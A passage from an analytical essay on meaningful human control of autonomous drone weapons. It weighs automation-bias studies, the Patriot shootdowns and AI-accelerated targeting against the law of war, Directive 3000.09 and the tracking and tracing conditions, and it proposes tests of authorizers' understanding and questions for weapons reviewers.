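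An experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, published in 2016, is more relevant to tracing because participants had to notice when a plan was wrong. Thirty people managed a group of uncrewed vehicles. For every mission, a software agent suggested two plans and recommended one. In three missions out of eight, it recommended the worse plan because it lacked outside information, such as what the commander wanted. The researchers compared three displays. One showed only the plans, a second added the agent's reasons, and a third also added its uncertainty.

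People chose better as the display revealed more, and neither their decision time nor their workload increased. This is good evidence that a display can help people catch a plan that doesn't fit the commander's purpose, such as one that destroys launchers in the west when the corridor is in the east. But the participants compared two plans that they could see in full, whereas the person who authorizes the launcher play approves a plan before its most important parts, the individual strikes, exist.

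### Following the machine's advice

A good display does not help if people stop thinking about what it shows. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on automation "automation bias". The opposite mistake, "algorithm aversion", is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one belonged to their own military or an enemy's. The researchers then gave them advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The researchers also told participants whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in development.

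Participants changed their answer in 23% of the cases where they could. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among people with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge of AI are the most likely to be overconfident in it.

If that is right, a short course might leave an authorizer more inclined to trust the drones than no course would. This would be a problem for the orchestrator, which the Pentagon wants ordinary servicemembers to use without special training. But the evidence is weak. The differences are small, and changing an answer was often correct. The researchers also did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so people with more background may have differed in other ways.

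*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment, run in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were also about 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. In trials where the AI was wrong, the figures were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

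The cadets were also better at the task. During practice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who can see the right answer for themselves have less reason to accept a wrong one. But once the researchers controlled for other differences, practice scores did not predict who followed bad advice, so skill alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Military education may explain it, although the researchers say they cannot prove this.

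The cadets were no better than the civilians at accepting correct advice from the AI, which both groups rejected in about 45% of trials. But the cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers said that the AI had been extensively tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. An authorizer needs the cadets' habit of considering how well tested the source of a recommendation is.

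Kahn and colleagues' experiment could measure errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice, but not errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Errors of omission matter most for a play, because after approving the launcher play, the authorizer receives no advice to accept or reject. Their main task is to notice when something has gone wrong and recall the team, often without any prompt. Kahn and colleagues also cite a finding that people make more errors of automation bias with machines that are consistently accurate than with ones whose accuracy varies. Authorizers may therefore become worse at catching the remaining mistakes as drones improve.

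### The Patriot shootdowns

Trained operators have killed people because they did not understand what an automated weapon was doing. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado on March 23 and a US Navy Hornet on April 2, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures involving the Patriot's automated tracking, its system for identifying friendly aircraft, and an established practice of defaulting to automated settings.

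The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. A British inquiry found that the criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, and that the crew's training had focused on generic threats and had not prepared them to recognize false alarms. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed too.

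In the second case, the software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the crew received an order to bring their launchers to "ready", which they did not take as an order to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready let it fire by itself.

Both crews had passed their training and had the authority to hold fire. The first crew approved the shot but did not know how loosely the software defined the threat. The second could operate the controls but did not foresee what one control would do in that mode. Each crew lacked a particular fact that someone else in the organization knew or could have found out. A certificate of course completion, which Directive 3000.09 requires, would not necessarily have revealed either gap.

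Operators can also fail by overriding a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew, under extreme stress, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 even though the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified it as civilian. An authorizer has to know which of the machine's outputs to trust and under what conditions, and a general attitude of trust or distrust is not enough.

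The Patriot cases also suggest that authorizing a play is not necessarily worse than having a human decide about each target. The crew that shot down the Tornado decided about that particular target in about a minute, without the knowledge to decide well. More time beforehand to study how the software classified aircraft might have helped them more than the power to approve the shot.

### A person in the loop at speed

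The US military has since greatly sped up targeting. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps used an AI system called Maven to do with 20 people what took 2,000 in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the war against Iran. He said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but that AI could reduce work that once took hours or even days to seconds.

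If 20 people do the work of 2,000, each person handles a hundred times as many targets. They can examine each target as carefully as their predecessors did only if all the work the software has taken over needs no checking.

Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026 told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The notice for the hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), names Representatives James McGovern and Chris Smith as hosts and lists the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions among its concerns. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, the Institute for Innovative Governance, the Carnegie Endowment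 for International Peace, Human Rights Watch and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, reports that armed forces are adopting AI to help them choose targets, select the kind of force and judge how much danger to civilians is acceptable. The organization has also warned that an operator who does not understand how and why a system reaches its conclusions may be unable to scrutinize the targets it recommends.

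These criticisms mainly concern people who approve targets suggested by software, so they apply to plays only indirectly. In one way they strengthen the case for deciding in advance. An article in Small Wars Journal describes a hypothetical operator who has been awake for 18 hours and has seconds to confirm a target under fire, and suggests that the click may become a ritual. But an army that rushes target approvals will probably rush play approvals too. An authorizer who has two minutes to read a play covering 24 square kilometers is approving more than the tired operator, under conditions that are no better.

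### Orders in plain language

Language models could make it harder to notice gaps in the authorizer's understanding. With an orchestrator, the authorizer has to understand a new plan for every order, and the fluent English description of the plan makes this feel easy.

However, a commander can understand the description of a plan without understanding the plan itself. Suppose a commander says, "Clear the launchers out of the east, but keep away from the village." The orchestrator replies that four drones will search the eastern sector and avoid the village, and the commander agrees. But the software has defined the village by its official boundary, and thirty families live just outside it. The commander understood the reply but doesn't know that the drones will treat those families' homes as outside the village.

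Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that developers optimize many language models for user engagement, which can encourage people to defer to them, and that the models can be confidently wrong. Commanders may trust a model's plans more than they should because it agrees readily and explains itself well. In Mercado's results, people chose better when the display showed the agent's reasons and uncertainty, which suggests a remedy. An orchestrator could draw its exact boundaries on the map, mark every building within 300 m of a place where it might strike, and show a simulated run in which a bus arrives. The commander would then be checking the plan itself, but this would take several minutes that the orchestrator was meant to save.

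### Asking authorizers to predict

Someone who understands a drone team should be able to predict what it will do, including when it will go wrong. Researchers could therefore test tracing directly by asking authorizers to predict the team's behavior before they approve a play, then running the team with simulated weapons and comparing what it does with the predictions.

The participants should be ordinary servicemembers who have taken the normal course. Each would receive the play, a map and the usual briefing, and then descriptions of a hundred scenes that might arise in the area. For each scene, they would predict whether the team will strike, hold fire or ask for help. They could use the display and ask the engineers questions for as long as real planning would allow, because the tracing condition is satisfied if a person is in a position to understand.

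The scoring needs care. Suppose the team behaves wrongly in 10 of the 100 scenes, and two authorizers make these predictions:

| | First authorizer | Second authorizer |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes in which they expect the team to go wrong | 0 | 16 |
| Real failures they foresee, out of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| False alarms | 0 | 8 |
| Correct predictions, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |

Both score 90%, but the first has assumed everything will work, while the second knows where the dangers are and could tighten the play's limits before anyone dies. The number of failures foreseen is therefore a much better measure of understanding than the overall score, as long as testers also count false alarms so that nobody can do well by predicting failure everywhere.

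The same experiment could show whether one person can combine what different people understand. Testers would give the scenes to engineers who know only the software, analysts who know only the area, and authorizers briefed by both groups. If the engineers and analysts each missed most of the failures and the authorizers foresaw them, a good briefing would be enough to give one person the combined understanding. If the authorizers did no better than the others, the army could not claim to understand the drone team just because it employs people who know all the parts.

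Opinio Juris objects that existing tests of AI reveal little about how people use it when they are stressed, short of time and working in a hierarchy. Some participants should therefore make their predictions late at night, with ten minutes to decide and a superior waiting for the answer. Others should return after six months, when they may have forgotten much of the course. Another group should predict the behavior of plans that an orchestrator has just written, since results for a stored play may not carry over to new plans.

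Testers would also ask every participant to name who would be accountable for a bad strike. An authorizer who foresees all ten failures but names the manufacturer has not met the second half of the tracing condition. An authorizer who foresees them, accepts responsibility and approves the play unchanged has met the whole condition, and is to blame if the team then kills someone in one of those ways.

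Nobody can derive a pass mark from the philosophy, though the mark should be higher when civilians live in the area. But some results would be hard to argue with. If authorizers with ordinary training foresaw most failures, opponents could no longer claim that such teams are beyond human understanding. If only the engineers foresaw them, an army would have to include engineers in the planning or restrict the play to places they had studied. If even the engineers, with full access to the software and a good map, could not tell where the team would go wrong, better training for authorizers would not help.

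## What tracking and tracing add to legal and policy compliance

Neither the law of war nor Directive 3000.09 requires an army to ask its authorizers for predictions, or to check that a drone team holds fire when an ambulance arrives and strikes when none does. These omissions would hardly matter if the existing rules produced the same restraint and understanding in other ways, and in some areas they nearly do.

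### The three standards side by side

| | Law of war | Directive 3000.09 | Tracking and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason to stop arises after approval | People must cancel or suspend the attack if the problem becomes apparent | The weapon must stop or seek input if it cannot keep within the intended limits | The people and machines together must respond to the reason |
| Reasons that count | Distinction, proportionality and precautions | The law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent | Every human moral reason that is relevant in the circumstances |
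| Things that could have happened but didn't | What the attackers could reasonably expect | The probability of unintended engagements, which must be acceptable | What the team would have done if the facts or reasons had been different |
| Understanding | Enough to take all feasible precautions | Trained operators, and commanders who understand the system's limitations | At least one person who understands the system and knows that others may blame them for its effects |
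| A person who approves each strike | No general requirement | No general requirement | Not required |
| Who must comply | States and individuals | The Pentagon | Nobody, unless an army adopts the conditions |

All three standards permit a play in which nobody watches the individual strikes. Article 36 and Asaro want more than this, but the tracking and tracing conditions do not require it. A live operator may still be necessary in practice, for example to pass on news of a ceasefire.

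Much of the last column has parallels in existing law. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that strict liability requires little more than having caused a harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The tracing condition resembles the criminal standard. It also resembles the doctrine of command responsibility, under which superiors can be guilty if they did nothing to stop crimes they should have known their subordinates were committing. "Should have known" is close to the tracing condition's "in a position to understand". But the doctrine applies to crimes by subordinates, so it doesn't cover what a drone does by itself, since a drone cannot commit a crime.

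Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that any arrangement that prevents responsibility gaps must include suitable legal and social rules.

The Department of Defense's directive includes "traceable", one of five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in February 2020. This principle requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that others can audit the methods and data. This would help investigators reconstruct a bad strike, but it does not require any particular person to be able to foresee the danger.

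### Four versions of the launcher play

Four variations on the twelve-drone play show where the standards part.

| Version | Law of war | Directive 3000.09 | Tracking and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky mission: no ambulance happens to arrive | The strikes are lawful, but the launch may not have been | Can pass if bad strikes are rare enough | Fails tracking |
| Green light: the authorizer trusts a signal they misunderstand | No crime if the mistake was honest | The weapon passes, but the authorizer may have been careless | Fails tracing if nobody was in a position to know better |
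| Named launchers: a person selects four targets | The same duties apply | No senior review | Fails tracking, as the lucky mission does |
| Wrong purpose: the team does exactly what a bad commander wants | Probably lawful in the example below | Passes | Meets tracing, while tracking depends on which version of the condition one accepts |

In the lucky mission, ambulances from a field hospital use the road past the launchers, and the drones' software has no category for them. No ambulance comes that afternoon, and the team destroys three launchers without harming any civilians. If an ambulance stops beside a launcher on one mission in 20, the unit has about a 60% chance of flying ten missions without incident. Its commander would probably take that clean record as proof that the drones are safe.

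An authorizer who knew about the hospital may have breached the duty to take feasible precautions, even though no civilian was harmed. But the breach may go unnoticed, because strikes that harm no civilians rarely lead to an inquiry. States must also prosecute grave breaches of Additional Protocol I, but its main list of grave breaches in attack covers only acts that cause death or serious injury.

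The directive deals with luck through probability, since it requires only that such strikes be acceptably rare. For any one mission,

chance of hitting an ambulance = chance that one arrives × chance that the team strikes anyway.

If an ambulance arrives on one mission in 1,000 and the drone team always strikes anyway, the team strikes with an ambulance present on 0.1% of missions, a rate officials might accept. The tracking condition concerns the chance that the team strikes once an ambulance has arrived, which is 100%.

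An army can satisfy the tracking condition by keeping its drones away from civilians, but only if encounters are rare because people responded to the reasons for sparing civilians. If planners arrange with the hospital to close the road for 40 minutes, people have responded to the reason for sparing the ambulance, and those people are part of the system. Nobody has responded to that reason if the road just happens to be quiet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that achieves worthy goals without tracking reasons to a person acting under a phobia or a potent drug, whose mind causes the behavior but lacks the rational control that responsibility requires.

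In the green-light version, the light on the lieutenant's display means the planning software has found a plan within the drones' fuel, time and map limits. The lieutenant, who authorizes the play, thinks it means the area is clear. A strike kills two farmworkers beside a launcher, although the drones have passed both senior reviews and the lieutenant has passed the course.

The reviews established that the weapon allows its users to exercise appropriate judgment, but users may still fail to do so. The directive separately requires those who authorize its use to take appropriate care. The lieutenant may have violated that requirement, but the weapon would still be approved. In a criminal court, the lieutenant could plead an honest mistake of fact.

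The play meets the tracing condition if the manual explains the light and the lieutenant had time to read it. The lieutenant was then in a position to understand what the drones might do, and is to blame for the deaths. But suppose the manual leaves the light out. The engineers know what it means but assume that the lieutenant checks for people, and the lieutenant assumes that the software has done so. In that case nobody satisfies the condition, and there is a responsibility gap.

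A weakness of the account is that a lieutenant who never opened the manual can satisfy the tracing condition. Tracing is supposed to help prevent harm, but a person who could have understood the light and didn't does nothing to prevent it. Since people readily defer to machines, an army that wants to protect the farmworkers should require the authorizer to actually understand the light. It could check this in a minute by asking the lieutenant to explain the light before the play starts.

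Naming four launchers as targets affects the review requirements more than the drones themselves. If the army buys a version of the system that has no "any launcher" mode, that version is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, although Pentagon guidance must require officials to document why the exemption applies. The drones still have no category for an ambulance. Another team that can hunt for any launcher might hold fire reliably, yet it would need both senior reviews.

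Treating the two teams differently makes sense because a person who selects each launcher can confirm that it isn't a truck, a fact the tracking condition also requires the system to get right. Selecting specific targets may also shorten the time between the last human look and the strike. But these benefits can disappear quickly. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one, which Tan thinks would arguably break the chain of human judgment.

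Tan also points out that a weapon's category depends on more than its technical abilities. Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision. Its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on whether to attack, so armed forces reportedly use a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The category shows who selects the targets, but not how the drones respond when circumstances change.

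In the wrong-purpose version, both sides have agreed to a ceasefire that starts at 18:00. At 17:10, the commander authorizes the play only to add to the unit's tally of destroyed launchers, and five launcher crews die. The area is free of civilians, the drones respond to every change the commander cares about, and the commander understands them perfectly.

The strikes are probably lawful, because enemy soldiers remain lawful targets until the ceasefire begins unless they surrender or can no longer fight. The ICRC argued in 2009 that attackers may use only as much force as they need for a legitimate military purpose, but some military lawyers deny that this is the law. The directive does not rule out the strikes either. It requires that a weapon's limits, and the way its design accounts for risks to others, be consistent with what commanders and operators intend. The White House memorandum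 of June 2026 calls for AI systems to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape their internal behavior to pursue given objectives, and the commander's team is highly steerable in this sense.

This play satisfies Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version of the tracking condition, and their account adds only the assurance that somebody is to blame. The play fails Veluwenkamp's version, because the pointlessness of the deaths is a reason against the strikes whether or not the commander cares about it. Only Veluwenkamp's version therefore adds moral reasons for restraint that neither the law nor the commander recognizes.

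That addition is hard to put into practice because few armies would accept drones that overrule lawful orders on moral grounds. The restraint would have to come from people, such as a senior officer who must approve any lethal play in the hours before a ceasefire. This would satisfy the tracking condition, which applies to people and machines together.

### What the critics get right

Jovana Davidovic (2023) argues in *On the Purpose of Meaningful Human Control of AI* that people who call for human control often fail to identify its purpose. Davidovic finds five common purposes, including safety, responsibility and dignity, and argues that different purposes require different institutions.

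The launcher play supports this. Someone who mainly wants safety should spend the money on test flights and need not care much who understands the drones, but responsibility requires a person who understood them beforehand. The tracking condition mainly serves safety, and the tracing condition mainly serves responsibility. Meeting both would not satisfy someone who objects on grounds of dignity, or voters who never agreed that their army should use lethal plays. Davidovic's criticism is therefore fair if anyone presents the two conditions as a complete answer to worries about autonomous weapons, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven claim only that they are necessary.

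In *The Many Meanings of Meaningful Human Control* (2023), Scott Robbins complains that writers use the phrase intuitively and that their competing accounts place requirements on different things. Official wording also varies. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, a British defense publication requires "appropriate human oversight", while the wider British framework refers to meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

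These phrases could lead to different verdicts on the same play. An officer who watches the screen throughout is involved, but may exercise no judgment. Robbins's complaint counts more against the phrase "meaningful human control" than against the two conditions, which people can state and test without using it. Still, the phrase oddly combines a requirement on a whole system (tracking) with a requirement on a person (tracing), and an army could easily satisfy one without the other. A reviewer who reports a single verdict on "control" would hide which condition failed.

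Other critics object that neither condition specifies a threshold. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that the necessary degree of responsiveness depends on the setting, so a service robot in healthcare should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop. The legal terms "feasible" and "excessive" are no more exact than this, and neither is the directive's "appropriate", but courts and military lawyers have applied the legal terms to many real cases. The directive also gives the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering a role in setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons, and the philosophical account has no equivalent role.

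The team in the lucky mission never responds to ambulances, so it fails at any threshold. But the account sets no threshold, so somebody must decide how much responsiveness is enough before it can be used to assess a team that holds fire for 19 ambulances out of 20. An army eager to use its drones will be tempted to choose the number after seeing the test results.

The conditions are not legally binding, so a commander who ignores them commits no offense. Binding rules don't guarantee compliance, though. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, which found that, according to officials, the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote their conditions as design requirements so that engineers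 and policymakers could use them while a weapon can still be changed. An army could put them into a contract or a test plan, and they would then bind at least the manufacturer.

### Verdiesen's oversight framework

Ilse Verdiesen, who studies accountability for autonomous weapons, has worked on the institutions that the account lacks. In *Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum define accountability as an obligation to explain one's actions to a forum. A forum could be a court, a parliamentary committee or a military inspectorate. They argue that comprehensive oversight needs control at three levels:

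- the technical level, which covers the weapon itself;
- the socio-technical level, which covers the people who use it and how they work with it;
- the governance level, which covers the institutions that supervise those people.

The framework also applies before, during and after a weapon's deployment. In the green-light case, engineers could label the light properly before deployment, and the unit could have the lieutenant explain it before each mission. During the mission, a second officer could watch the video feed for people near the launchers. Afterwards, the lieutenant's superiors would have to explain the farmworkers' deaths to an inspectorate with the power to suspend the play.

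This improves on the two conditions alone. It shows who would have to act and at which level each of Davidovic's purposes belongs, since test flights serve safety at the technical level and a vote in parliament serves democratic consent at the governance level. It also helps in the wrong-purpose case, where the fault lies in the commander's aim and better drones would not correct it. It provides no thresholds, but an institution that oversees a weapon could set them and refuse to change them later.

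The framework helps less while the drones are in the air. No court or parliament can act within 40 minutes, so governance during the mission is limited to what superior officers can see and stop. If the enemy jams the radio link, they may be unable to see or stop anything. The framework also binds an army only if a government adopts it. It describes what governments should set up, but it doesn't resolve the complaint that no government is required to do so.

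*Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (2021), a second paper, by Verdiesen, Andrea Aler Tubella and Dignum, raises a further difficulty. It applies this kind of oversight to military surveillance drones by turning values such as accountability into concrete requirements that people can observe before and after a flight. Overseers need not know how the drone's software works, and the method does not depend on the operator's technical fluency.

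That makes the method practical, and it suits the tracking condition well, because testers don't need to inspect a team's software to observe whether it holds fire. But the tracing condition requires someone who understands what the drones can do. If the observable requirements include only a training certificate and a signed order, the army can meet them all even if the lieutenant misreads the light. Overseers would need to add an observable test of understanding, such as asking authorizers for predictions. They would also have to do more before the flight than they do for surveillance drones, because a later inquiry cannot undo the deaths a lethal team causes.

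### Three questions for a weapons reviewer

A reviewer could apply the account's additions without mentioning meaningful human control. The directive's January 2023 text has provisions close to each of the following questions but does not include the questions themselves.

1. *For each kind of change that should stop a strike, how often does the team hold fire when the change occurs, and how often does it strike in the same scene without the change?* The directive requires realistic tests, and before formal development reviewers must verify that the design accounts for risks to non-targets. A weapon could satisfy both requirements because ambulances are rare where it flies. Nothing in the directive makes testers report the team's response to each kind of change or compare matching scenes.

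2. *Which moral reasons against a strike fall outside the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent, and who has the power to act on them?* One of the AI principles requires personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and care, which could cover such reasons. But the directive does not require anyone to identify them, and it describes the weapon's limits in terms of what the commander and operator intend.

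3. *Which single person will understand what this play may do in this area, and know that they will answer for it, before it starts, and how will the army check?* The directive requires certified operators, training that helps operators and commanders understand the system's limitations, and personnel who remain responsible for AI. These may all be different people. The directive does not require one person to combine the understanding with the responsibility, or require anyone to test that person's grasp of a particular play.

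The third question needs some adjustment in practice because senior officials review a weapon long before a lieutenant calls a play with it, so they cannot name the lieutenant. They can instead ask for the procedure that will identify the right person before each mission, and for evidence from exercises that the procedure works.

The first question would fit most easily into present policy. The White House memorandum gave officials 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. It also defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Testing for robustness is close to testing what the team would do if circumstances were different, but only if "performance" includes holding fire. Otherwise, a team that kept destroying launchers at the same rate after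 the ambulances arrived would count as robust.

The second question is the hardest to answer, and reviewers will rarely get a complete list, but even a partial answer would be useful. If they learned that only the commander can stop a lawful but pointless attack in the launcher play, they would know that the play has no safeguard against a commander who wants such an attack.

The named-launcher team is exempt from the senior reviews, so someone else would have to ask the questions about it, such as the lawyers who review the weapon or the officials who document the exemption.
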